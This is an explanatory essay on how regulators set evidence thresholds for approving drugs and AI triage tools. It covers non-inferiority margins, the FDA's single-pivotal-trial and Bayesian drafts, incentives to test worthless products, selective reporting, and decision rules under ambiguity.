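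Suppose earlier trials found that the old drug prevents 12 deaths per 100 patients, with a confidence interval from 8 to 16. A cautious regulator starts from 8, the low end. It might lower that to 6 because general care has improved since those trials and the drug may now prevent fewer deaths. If the regulator then requires a new drug to keep at least half of that effect, the margin is 3 deaths per 100 patients.

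The discounts make the trial much larger. If 20 of every 100 patients die on either drug, a company needs about 3,700 patients in each group for a 90 percent chance of proving that its drug is within 3 deaths per 100 of the old one. With a margin of 12 deaths per 100, it would need only about 230 patients in each group, but it could then win approval for a drug that did nothing.

The step from 12 to 8 covers sampling uncertainty, and the step from 8 to 6 covers doubt about whether the old evidence still applies. So a fixed standard can include an allowance for model uncertainty, like the model factor that European spacecraft engineers use. The allowance reflects doubt about the old drug, and every challenger faces the same margin, whether it is a familiar kind of medicine or a new one. Someone still has to choose the size of the allowance. The FDA says these trials are credible when the old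 drug has shown a large and consistent effect in similar patients, which limits how much depends on that choice.

An AI developer might want to compare each new version of a product with the version before it. If the regulator allows each version to make 0.1 more errors per 1,000 uses than the last, a triage tool that starts at 0.5 errors per 1,000 can reach 1 per 1,000 after five updates without failing a comparison. Measuring every version against the original limit prevents this.

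### When testing a worthless drug is profitable

The pool of applicants has been treated as fixed so far, but it depends on the approval rule. Suppose a trial costs C, approval earns the company R, and a worthless drug passes with probability τ. A company that tests a drug it knows to be worthless can expect to make τR − C, which is a profit whenever τ is greater than C/R.

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Aleksey Tetenov, who published it in 2016. Tetenov noted that companies have many unpromising drugs they could test, since an estimated 30,000 candidates are abandoned for every one that reaches a late-stage trial. If the false-approval rate rises above C/R, companies have a financial reason to test them all, and nearly every approved drug could be worthless.

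An example from Bates and colleagues shows how sudden the change can be. A trial costs 1 and approval earns 100, so C/R is 1 percent. One company in a hundred has a promising drug, with an 80 percent chance of working, and the others have drugs that do nothing. When the false-approval rate is just under 1 percent, only the companies with promising drugs run trials, and about 3 percent of approved drugs are worthless (calculated from the paper's assumptions). At 1 percent, the other companies can break even, and if they all apply, about 93 percent of approved drugs are worthless.

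Bates and colleagues then asked how far below C/R the rate τ needs to be. A company that expects at least to break even must believe its chance of approval is at least C/R. Worthless drugs can account for at most τ of that chance, so they make up at most τ ÷ (C/R) of approvals. Setting τ at C/(4R) therefore keeps their share at or below 25 percent. Bates and colleagues accepted this share because rejecting an effective drug usually harms society more than approving an ineffective one. Decision theorists try to make that comparison disease by disease.

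The regulator doesn't need to know how promising any drug is, because the company reveals something about that by paying for the trial. Bates and colleagues also proved that false approvals stay under the same limit even if the companies' beliefs are wrong, as long as the companies, taken together, are not losing money.

The table assumes a total trial cost of $50 million, as they do. The last column comes from their results, and the others follow from the same formulas.

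| Revenue if approved | C/R | Proposed rate, C/4R | Expected profit on a worthless drug at a 2.5% false-approval rate | The same at 0.0625% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 1.25% | −$25 million | −$49 million |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.125% | $200 million | −$44 million |
| $100 billion | 0.05% | 0.0125% | $2.45 billion | $13 million |

A single trial at the usual threshold has a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, and two independent trials have a combined rate of 0.0625 percent. Bates and colleagues concluded that requiring two trials is stricter than necessary for drugs worth $1 billion to $10 billion, but not strict enough for a $100 billion drug. Their model probably overstates the danger because it assumes that a worthless drug earns as much as a good one. But insurers may refuse to pay for a drug with doubtful benefits, and patients may sue.

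This argument supports only part of the fixed-standard view. It gives the regulator a strong reason not to relax the required confidence for companies that can't afford much data. But it also implies that the confidence level should vary by product, depending on what approval is worth and what the test costs. The age of the technology matters only if it changes one of those two numbers.

### One trial or two

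For decades the FDA usually expected two successful trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 two senior officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one sound trial plus "confirmatory evidence" would normally be enough. That evidence can include results from related drugs or laboratory work on how the drug acts. Congress had allowed approval on this basis since 1997, and the agency had already granted it often, especially for cancer drugs.

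Prasad and Makary acknowledged the statistical argument for the old default of two trials. A second trial cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because the company "must be lucky twice". But they argued that this matters most when companies have little reason to think a substance will work, and that modern companies know a great deal about a drug's biology before starting a large trial.

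Tetenov's result is a reason for some caution about that reply, since what companies choose to test depends partly on the rule. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. If passing one trial at the 2.5 percent level were enough, a company could expect to profit from testing a worthless drug whenever approval was worth more than 40 times the trial's cost. That threshold is $1.2 billion to $6 billion, and some drugs earn far more.

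The FDA does intend to look at more than one threshold. In its June 2026 draft, the agency expects either strong confirmatory evidence, generally from related trials, or a single trial that is "highly persuasive". Such a trial would typically enroll a broad population, lose track of few patients, and show consistent benefits on several measures. The agency may still ask for a second trial if the first has a particular weakness.

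The calculation of 6 in 10,000 also assumes that false positives in the two trials are independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that a shared design flaw would make both trials favor an inert drug, the false-approval rate is about 1 percent, not 0.06 percent. The FDA notes in the draft that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than an exact repeat. A second trial at the same hospitals, with the same measurements, mostly reduces sampling uncertainty, which a company could also do by enlarging the first trial.

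The policy is not final, as the FDA labels the June document a draft "not for implementation". A December 2026 trade article, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, reports that the comment period closed on September 22 and that both officials have left the posts they held in February. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the change.

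European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only when the statistical evidence is considerably stronger than the usual threshold, according to Clinical Supply Leader. In September 2026 the regulators' leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". The European approach is closer to the fixed-standard view because a company that submits fewer trials needs a stronger result.

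### Cheap tests and selective reporting

AI developers can run a test for far less than $50 million. Suppose a developer pays doctors $10 per answer to grade a triage tool, and approval is worth $3 million. A test of 3,000 uses costs $30,000, so C/R is 1 percent. A tool with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, which just fails to beat the limit, gets through 3,000 uses without an error about 5 percent of the time, so its maker can expect $150,000 in revenue from a $30,000 test.

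Under the C/4R proposal, the regulator would ask for about 5,400 error-free uses. This longer test costs $54,000, so C/4R is 0.45 percent, which is also the chance that a tool at the limit would pass. If automatic grading cut the cost per answer a thousandfold, to one cent, the required number of uses would only roughly double, to about 11,550. A good tool would rarely get through that many without an error, but its maker could afford a much longer test that allowed for some.

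Repeated tests are a bigger problem. The developer of the borderline tool could repeat the $30,000 test with fresh cases until the tool passed, and report only that test. On average this would take 20 attempts and cost $600,000, much less than the $3 million the developer would earn. In general, the average cost of eventually passing is C/τ, which is below R exactly when τ is above C/R. So if a bad product is worth testing once, it is worth testing until it passes. The regulator would approve almost every such product while thinking it was taking a 5 percent risk.

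Bates and colleagues trace this concern to 1959, when Theodore Sterling and Gordon Tullock separately pointed out that if journals publish only positive findings, many of those findings may be false. AI developers have more ways to select a favorable result than most scientists, since they can vary the prompt, the model version and the grading method. Li and colleagues' bound protects against a developer who keeps checking one test, but not against one who runs 20 tests and reports the best.

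Drug regulators respond by asking for the analysis plan in advance and counting every relevant trial. Under the FDA's draft, a sound trial that rules out a meaningful benefit can cast doubt on a successful one. But disclosure is imperfect. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 through 2024 and found that researchers took, on average, longer than the one year the law allows to post their results.

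An AI regulator could require developers to register each test before running it and to report every attempt. It could also keep its own test cases secret and charge for each try. Without a rule like these, the 95 percent confidence in a developer's report means very little, because nobody outside the company knows how many tests it ran.

Bates and colleagues argue that drug companies must be choosing their trials sensibly, since they stay in business. This reassurance is also weaker for AI, because an AI company with patient investors can lose money on its products for years. Its willingness to pay for a test is therefore weaker evidence that it expects the product to be good.

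### Should the confidence level be the same for everything?

The usual 95 percent confidence level is a convention. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (Lee, 2023) gives 2.5 percent as the typical false-positive rate for a one-sided test and 10 or 20 percent as the typical chance of missing a real effect. Applying those numbers to everything ignores differences in what patients stand to lose. When an effective treatment is rejected, a patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment loses much more than someone with a mild rash and several creams to choose from.

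The FDA accepts part of this objection. Under its draft, the agency may allow a false-positive rate above 2.5 percent after considering how serious the disease is, whether patients have other treatments, and how many people a trial could realistically enroll. The company has to justify the rate and agree on it with the agency before the trial.

The draft also allows for a stricter limit on the false-positive rate. When the prior chance that a drug works is low, for instance because scientists poorly understand both the disease and the drug's action, the FDA says the usual limit of 2.5 percent may let through too many false positives. Suppose a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If half of all tested drugs work, about 3 percent of successful trials are false positives. If only a tenth work, 20 percent are. To bring that share back to 3 percent, the FDA would have to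 lower the limit to about 0.28 percent, and the trial would need about 56 percent more patients.

This comes close to setting a stricter bar for immature technology, and it avoids double counting because the prior reflects what people knew before the trial. A regulator could reason the same way about B. If engineers understand how A reaches its recommendations but nobody understands how B does, the regulator might start with less confidence in B and require a 99 percent bound instead of a 95 percent one. B would then be allowed at most two errors in 10,000 uses, instead of the four allowed under the ordinary rule.

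Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that companies ask the FDA for examples of when it would use a looser or a stricter threshold. The request is reasonable because without examples, a company can't tell how large its trial has to be, and the fixed standard loses much of its predictability. The best version of this view is probably one limit on harm for everyone and a short list, published in advance, of confidence levels for different situations.

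### Who can afford the proof

A fixed standard also favors companies with more money. Suppose two triage tools each have a true rate of 0.5 errors per 1,000 uses, and testing costs $10 per use. A company with $1 million can afford 100,000 test uses, and its tool is almost certain to pass. A company with $30,000 can afford only 3,000, which gives its tool a 22 percent chance. If the second tool fails, patients lose a tool as good as the first because its maker couldn't afford more testing.

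Lighter requirements may not help smaller or independent researchers. Kaplan found that the number of studies behind each new drug fell steadily after 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. Over the same years, industry sponsored a growing share of the studies, while the number backed by the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, fell. These trends don't show that lighter requirements caused the shift in sponsorship, but they give no sign that requiring fewer studies brings in a wider range of researchers.

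Letting companies borrow evidence could help, because a small company with a drug from a well-studied class would need less new data. The FDA's draft permits this in principle, but Arnold & Porter explain that a company relying on the agency's earlier findings about someone else's drug may face patent claims and delays, and that a company seeking full approval for a biological product generally can't rely on them at all. Companies can most easily reuse their own evidence, and older companies have more of it.

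Public money for testing conflicts with the incentive argument, though it seems a natural answer. The cost of the trial discourages companies from testing worthless products. If a government pays for the test, C falls toward zero, and the safe false-approval rate falls with it.

A deposit would preserve the deterrent. The government could pay for a 100,000-use test and require the developer to put down $160,000, refunded only if its tool passes. A tool at the limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing, so if approval is worth $3 million, its maker would lose slightly more on average than it gained. The maker of the good tool would lose its deposit less than 1 percent of the time, for an average loss of under $1,600, but it would still have to raise the $160,000 first.

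## The case for weighing expected benefit and harm

Someone who reasons from expected value would not start from 95 percent confidence, or from any other fixed level. Suppose a regulator's decision costs F if it approves a bad product, M if it refuses a good one, and nothing if it decides correctly. If p is the probability that the product is good, approval has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and refusal has an expected cost of p × M. Approval costs less when

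p > F / (F + M)

A regulator who thinks the two mistakes equally bad should therefore approve any product that is more likely good than bad. If false approval is four times as bad as false rejection, p has to exceed 80 percent, and if it is 19 times as bad, 95 percent.

Under this rule, the amount of evidence matters only through its effect on p. In the earlier example with two possible error rates for System B, one reviewer was 83 percent confident in the lower rate after seeing the evidence, and a skeptic was 36 percent confident. If a false approval is four times as bad as a false refusal, the first reviewer should approve B and the skeptic should refuse it. Neither should add a further margin because B is new, since those percentages already reflect their doubts about new systems.

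It is harder to agree on how to weigh the harms than on the algebra. Many people think a death that a drug causes is worse than a death it could have prevented. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, represent this attitude with a weight w on deaths from side effects. Someone with a w of 1.5 would barely accept a drug that had a 15 percent chance of saving them and a 10 percent chance of killing them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favor a w of 1, which maximizes a patient's chance of staying alive. They think the FDA puts too much weight on harmful approvals, partly to avoid blame.

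### How weak evidence moves the bar

Suppose each product has a true safety score, and a good product is one that scores at least T. Before the test, the regulator expects a score of about μ, with variance τ². The test adds random error with variance σ². If both follow bell curves, the regulator's best estimate after seeing a measured score x is a weighted average of x and μ:

estimate = (τ²x + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

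The noisier the test, the closer the estimate stays to μ. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the regulator should approve when the estimate is at least T. Solving for x gives the lowest measured score that should pass:

bar = T + (σ²/τ²) × (T − μ)

Suppose the required score is 70 and τ is 10. If the regulator expects products of this kind to score 60, the bar is 72.5 with a fairly accurate test (σ = 5) and 80 with a noisy one (σ = 10). If the regulator expects 80, the bar is 67.5 with the accurate test and 60 with the noisy one. Weak evidence therefore raises the bar only when the regulator expects a score below the standard. When the expected score is above the standard, weak evidence lowers the bar, because a mediocre result on a noisy test is little reason to reject a product that the regulator had good reason to trust.

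That conclusion assumes that the two possible errors are equally bad. If p must exceed a higher level, the bar rises by z × σ × √(1 + σ²/τ²), where z is the number of standard deviations for that level (0.84 for 80 percent). The last two columns of the table include this term.

| Prior expectation | Equal costs, σ = 5 | Equal costs, σ = 10 | False approval four times as costly, σ = 5 | False approval four times as costly, σ = 10 |
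|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.5 | 80 | 77.2 | 91.9 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 74.7 | 81.9 |
| 80 | 67.5 | 60 | 72.2 | 71.9 |

With unequal costs, weak evidence also raises the bar for a product that the regulator expects to meet the standard exactly. For one with a prior expectation of 80, the two effects nearly cancel. (A regulator with that prior is already 84 percent confident before any test, so it could approve the product without one.)

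The same formula helps explain the two views already described. A building collapse is far worse than using some extra steel, so a structural engineer's z is large, and the engineer needs to make a column much stronger when the evidence is thin. If the regulator has almost no prior opinion, τ is very large and the bar becomes T + zσ. With z at 1.645, that is the ordinary 95 percent confidence bound. So a decision theorist would choose the usual fixed standard if they had no prior opinion and thought false approval was 19 times as harmful as false rejection.

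The formula treats doubt about whether the test represents real use as extra variance. Suppose σ is 5, the prior expectation is 60, the costs are equal, and the regulator thinks that test scores typically differ from real-world performance by 10 points in either direction. The total variance is then 25 + 100, and the bar rises from 72.5 to 82.5. More testing of the same kind could never bring it below 80. This is sensible for a test built on tidy case descriptions, if someone can justify the figure of 10.

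Viscusi and Zeckhauser go further, arguing that a regulator should prefer the less certain of two options with the same expected risk. Suppose an old treatment reliably saves 1 life a year per 1,000 patients, and a new one is equally likely to save 5 a year or cause 3 extra deaths, which also averages 1 saved. If the regulator can tell after a year which is true and go back to the old treatment if necessary, trying the new one saves an average of 28 lives over ten years, compared with 10 for the old one, though this gain depends on someone measuring the harm.

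### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Developers typically build several versions of a product and submit the one with the best results, which are usually partly luck. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three measurements will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to be 0.85 lower than measured. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

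The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ. If the values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that figure from the 0.22 reported in *The Optimizer's Curse* after a reader pointed out an error in the simulation.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that the highest-scoring option can still be the best choice even though its score is too optimistic. A reader of the post added that this overestimation comes up constantly in early medical research, where samples are so small that the best-looking candidate often has the most inflated result.

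The curse gives a regulator a reason to be stricter when evidence is weak, because noisier tests inflate the best score more. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a triage tool, all with a true score of 65. The best of the ten will score about 73 on average if σ is 5 and about 80 if σ is 10, so in both cases it appears to beat the required 70.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate toward a prior expectation, as the formula above does, and to choose among the adjusted figures. If the priors are right, the expected disappointment disappears. But the regulator also has to know what the developer tried. With equal costs and a prior expectation of 60, a single version with a true score of 65 passes about 7 percent of the time. If the developer tests ten such versions and reports only the best result, it passes about 50 percent of the time. A regulator who saw all ten results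 could easily tell that the versions' true scores were all about 65.

### Twenty-five diseases

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on F and M comes from drug approval. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) modeled a trial in which half the patients receive a new drug and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. The drug either has a fixed, modest benefit (an eighth of the standard deviation of patients' outcomes) or has no benefit and harmful side effects, and each possibility starts with a probability of 50 percent. They chose the trial's size and passing score together to minimize the total expected harm to patients.

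They estimated the harm of each wrong decision from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. For each disease, they added the deaths in a year to the years people lived with disability, weighted by how severe the disability was. They then divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gave a severity between 0 and 1, which they used as the harm per patient of refusing an effective drug. The severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For the harm of approving a useless drug, they applied the same formula to the harmful effects of medical treatment in general and used the result, 0.07, for every disease.

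The model also counts harm during the trial. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer its side effects. If it works, every extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each group uses up 4 percent of the drug's total benefit.

The table shows six of their 25 diseases. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how confident a regulator would have to be that a drug works before approving it.

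| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 12% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% | 13% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% | 40% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 57% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 59% |

The best false-approval rate was above the usual 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five, which include prostate cancer, breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. Prostate cancer gets a strict threshold because many patients live with it for years under existing treatment, so in this model a useless drug does them more harm than the lack of a new one. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked out what kind of disease would justify the usual practice. A trial with a 2.5 percent false-approval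 rate and a 90 percent chance of detecting a real benefit would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 that affects about 17,500 Americans.

If half of all tested drugs work, a false-approval rate of 27.9 percent means that only 22 percent of approved drugs would be useless. In *Decision Analysis and FDA Drug Review*, Mendeloff asked whether the FDA should ever approve a drug that its reviewers believe is probably ineffective. For pancreatic cancer, the two-cost rule implies that it should whenever the chance that the drug works is better than about 1 in 11, which is probably more surprising than the false-approval rate.

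The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reports ranges instead of single figures but reaches the same overall conclusion. The best rate is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

### If the assumptions are wrong

The pancreatic figure is very sensitive to two inputs. The first two rows of the table come from the working paper, and the others come from solving its equations with different numbers.

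| Assumptions for pancreatic cancer | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|
| As published: 50% of drugs work, harm of 0.07 per patient | 27.9% |
| 60% of drugs work | 51.2% |
| 10% of drugs work | 3.9% |
| A useless drug does 10 times as much harm | 3.6% |
| A useless drug does 100 times as much harm | 1.4% |

A small change in the prior, from 50 to 60 percent, nearly doubles the best rate. With a 60 percent prior, under the paper's cost figures, approving the drug with no trial costs about 10 percent less than running the best trial, because a trial delays a drug that probably works. Few people would accept that for a drug nobody has tested on a large group, which suggests that the model leaves something out. One omission is the value of the trial's results to later research.

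The harm figure of 0.07 is an average over all kinds of medical treatment, and a new drug could be far more harmful. Multiplying the figure by 10 removes nearly all of the case for leniency. Multiplying it by 100 lowers the rate only to 1.4 percent, because patients in the trial also face the greater harm, which makes the best trial smaller than at 10 times the harm. That smaller trial misses an effective drug about 27 percent of the time.

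The working paper also assumes that an effective drug would have cured everyone, so it counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of refusing one. If the drug would have relieved a tenth of the burden, the best rate is again 3.6 percent, since only the ratio of the two harms matters. A tenth seems closer to what most new cancer drugs achieve, so 27.9 percent is probably much too high for a typical one. The ranking of diseases is more believable than the individual rates, because applying the same generous assumption to every disease doesn't change their order.

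The approval rule can also change the prior, because a loose threshold makes worthless drugs profitable to test. If companies tested so many of them that only one in ten tested drugs worked, a false-approval rate of 27.9 percent would mean that about 72 percent of approved drugs were useless.

### Asking patients what they would accept

Burden-of-disease figures do not measure how patients weigh a longer life against the risk of dying in surgery. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices. The devices differed in rates of death and complications, and in how many extra years they offered with marked or with moderate limits on physical activity. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much well-being a patient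 would lose if regulators approved a useless device or refused a good one.

For a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best false-approval rate was 3.2 percent, which gave an 83.2 percent chance of approving an effective device. At the usual rate of 2.5 percent, a trial of that size would have roughly an 80 percent chance. The best rate could fall below 2.5 percent for patients who were more averse to risk, or for devices with more serious complications.

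Six device makers and the FDA paid for the study, and several authors worked for the makers. Companies generally benefit from looser thresholds, so a result this close to the convention is reassuring. It also shows how much the threshold depends on where the values for benefit and harm come from, since patients with a serious disease asked for only slightly more leniency than they already had. But 3.2 percent is an average, and as a single threshold it is too loose for the cautious patients and too strict for the others, unless doctors can steer each group toward different devices.

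A regulator of triage tools could run a similar survey, asking people how many unnecessary trips to an emergency department they would accept to avoid one dangerous delay. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that an advisory board of patients, doctors, company executives and officials estimate such harms, and that the FDA keep the final decision.

### Who sets the prior for a new kind of system?

*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, sums up the objection to Smith and Winkler's remedy with the question "where do you get these pdf's?" (A pdf here is a probability density function, the curve that describes a prior.) A regulator assessing a new blood-pressure pill can count how many earlier pills worked, but for a new kind of AI system it first has to decide which earlier products are similar enough to include.

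That choice can determine the outcome. A regulator who treats B as another chatbot, like the three mentioned earlier, would start out very doubtful that it makes fewer than 1 serious error per 1,000 uses. Another regulator might compare B with older symptom checkers, or with its maker's previous products, and start out much more hopeful. The two-cost rule gives no basis for choosing between these comparisons.

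More data reduces the disagreement, sometimes quickly. In the two-rate example, each additional 1,000 error-free uses multiplies the odds in B's favor by about 4.5. With an 80 percent threshold, the skeptic who began at 10 percent would approve B after about 1,300 more error-free uses, and one who began at 1 percent would approve it after about 2,900. In the second case, B's total would be 4,900 uses, close to the 4,750 that the ordinary 95 percent bound requires. So even a very skeptical reviewer need not require much more data than the usual fixed standard does. The example assumes that both reviewers agree on the two possible rates and that the test represents real patients.

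A developer benefits from a favorable prior and, once it has one, can also benefit from a poor test. Suppose the regulator expects a product to score 80 when its true score is 65, and treats both mistakes as equally bad. With the accurate test, the bar is 67.5 and the product passes 31 percent of the time. With the noisy test, the bar is 60 and it passes 69 percent of the time. A developer that knew its product was poor would choose the noisy test. If the regulator expected 60, the product would pass about 7 percent of the time with either test. A regulator can protect itself by setting the size of the test and accepting only priors based on data that outsiders can check.

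### The FDA's draft on Bayesian trials

Bayesian statistical methods combine a prior with new data. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) summarizes a draft the agency published in January 2026 on using these methods to show that a drug works. A company has to choose its prior before the trial, justify it, and explain how much it influences the result.

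*Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026* (Viele, 2026) describes several ways for a company to define success in a trial. The company can use Bayesian calculations but set the threshold for success so that an ineffective drug still passes only 2.5 percent of the time, as most Bayesian trials submitted to the FDA have done. Or the company and the agency can agree that a certain probability of benefit is high enough, or agree on numerical values for the drug's benefits and risks and use those to set the threshold.

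The last of these is an official version of the two-cost rule, but the FDA says little about it. Witold Więcek, who works on Bayesian methods for policy, noted in a blog post that the FDA discusses weighing the two approval errors in a single paragraph. He found it hard to imagine anyone confidently building a trial around it.

The larger change is that the FDA no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when a prior contains substantial outside information. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, called this "a major break from the past." They see the logic, since the rate describes what would happen if the drug had no effect, and the prior information may already make that unlikely. But they warn that companies could use a favorable prior to slip in optimistic assumptions. As safeguards, they suggest that the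 company state the prior clearly and that reviewers be able to see how it influences the result.

According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, the biostatistician Scott Evans and his co-authors argued that wider use of Bayesian methods could undermine the replicability and reliability of trials. Viele explains that borrowing earlier results can push the false-positive rate far above 2.5 percent when the earlier and current trials disagree, though it can lower the rate below 2.5 percent when they match.

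The existing system also has priors. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and that it approved some drugs on a second review because officials had reinterpreted the same evidence. A written prior would at least give critics something specific to challenge.

Companies mostly want to know what to expect. RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods* reports that the trade group BIO asked the agency to clarify when a trial still has to meet the traditional false-positive limit. Viele raises a related fairness problem. Two companies with similar drugs could face different requirements if their reviewers hold different priors, and a company could lose an agreed prior when a reviewer leaves. In the earlier example with the noisy test and equal costs, moving the prior expectation from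 60 to 80 changes the bar by 20 points.

Arjas and Gasbarra (2026), in *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?*, propose separate priors for the regulator and the company. The regulator approves the prior used to decide that a drug works, and limits the probability that this conclusion is false. The company uses its own prior only to decide whether to abandon the trial. The company's optimism could then keep a trial running at its own expense, but could not help the drug win approval.

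The FDA's draft also allows pessimistic priors, which the agency considers reasonable after several failed programs in the same area or when only a small improvement is plausible (Healthcare Economist, 2026). This works well for Alzheimer's drugs, which have a long history of failure. A new kind of triage tool may have no failures on record only because nobody has looked for them, so its regulator would have to decide how pessimistic to be without that history.

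## The case for caution when probabilities are unknown

Some decision theorists think that when careful reviewers start from very different priors, the regulator should not have to pick one and should instead look for an option that performs acceptably under all of them. This idea draws heavily on a thought experiment with colored balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each color, and nobody knows the mix in the other. A player wins $100 by naming the color of the ball drawn. Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they feel the same about black. If those choices came from probabilities, red and black would each have less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances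 have to add up to 100 percent.

A version with a single urn shows the conflict more directly. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. They also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with yellow added to both, so the preference should not have changed. The statistician Leonard Savage had made this a basic principle of rational choice, the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg pointed out the conflict to many people who knew the theory well, and a number of them, including Savage, decided to keep their choices.

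Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what bothered people about the unknown urn. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on whether the sources agree, so it can be high even when there are plenty of data. The evidence for a triage tool tested on 100,000 cases is still ambiguous if nobody knows whether those cases resemble real patients.

People also accept slightly worse odds to avoid ambiguity. Many still preferred the known urn when Ellsberg changed its mix to 49 winning balls and 51 losing ones. A regulator makes a similar choice when it turns down a new system that looks a little better than the old one. People were more willing to bet on the unknown urn after seeing a small sample from it, such as one red ball and one black, but they would still pay much less for that bet than for one on the known urn.

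### One decision under several rules

Suppose present practice causes 10 deaths per 100,000 patients, and a new system would cause somewhere between 4 and 14. A regulator who takes the midpoint of 9 as the expected number will approve the new system.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, proposed a rule that uses the whole range. The decision maker starts with a set C of probability distributions that the evidence does not exclude, and values each option by its worst expected result in that set:

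value of an option = min over p in C of E_p[u]

Here u is the value of each outcome and E_p is the average under distribution p. The maxmin rule is to choose the option whose lowest average is highest. This accounts for the choices in Ellsberg's single urn. A $100 bet on red is worth $33 under every distribution, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. A bet on "black or yellow" is always worth $67, while one on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33. In the medical example, the worst case is 14 deaths with the new system and 10 without it, so a regulator who follows maxmin refuses the new system.

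Ellsberg thought that looking only at the worst case would waste whatever evidence there was about the likely one. He suggested a weighted average of the two, with a weight ρ that expresses confidence in the best estimate:

ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case)

For the new system, this is 9ρ + 14(1 − ρ), which falls below 10 once ρ exceeds 0.8. So the regulator would need to be quite confident in the estimate of 9, and more testing could provide that confidence.

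The "smooth" model blends the possibilities differently. In the formula from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, a person prefers option f to option g when

E_μ φ(E_π u(f)) ≥ E_μ φ(E_π u(g))

Each π is a candidate probability distribution, and μ is the weight the person gives to each candidate. The function φ describes how the person feels about not knowing which candidate is right. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected value. If φ curves so that bad candidates count extra, the person is averse to ambiguity.

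Suppose the regulator thinks the new system's true rate is equally likely to be 4 or 14, and uses the square of the death rate as the penalty. The average penalty is (16 + 196)/2 = 106, against 100 for present practice, so the regulator refuses the new system. If the regulator spreads the weight evenly over the range from 4 to 14, the average penalty is about 89 and the regulator accepts the new system. The model separates how ambiguous the situation is from how much the regulator minds the ambiguity, while maxmin combines them. But the regulator has to supply the weights, μ, and someone who could not defend a prior over death rates will have the same trouble defending μ.

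Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage, compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. If the regulator approves the system and its true rate is 14, the regret is 4 deaths per 100,000, because present practice would have caused only 10. If the regulator refuses it and the true rate is 4, the regret is 6. Approval has the smaller maximum regret, so a regulator using this rule approves the system.

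The regulator can do better by splitting the patients. If a share x of them get the new system, the regret is 4x when the true rate is 14 and 6(1 − x) when it is 4. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.6. Giving the new system 60 percent of cases limits the regret to 2.4 deaths per 100,000, whatever the truth turns out to be. (The economist Charles Manski has built a drug-approval policy on this kind of reasoning.)

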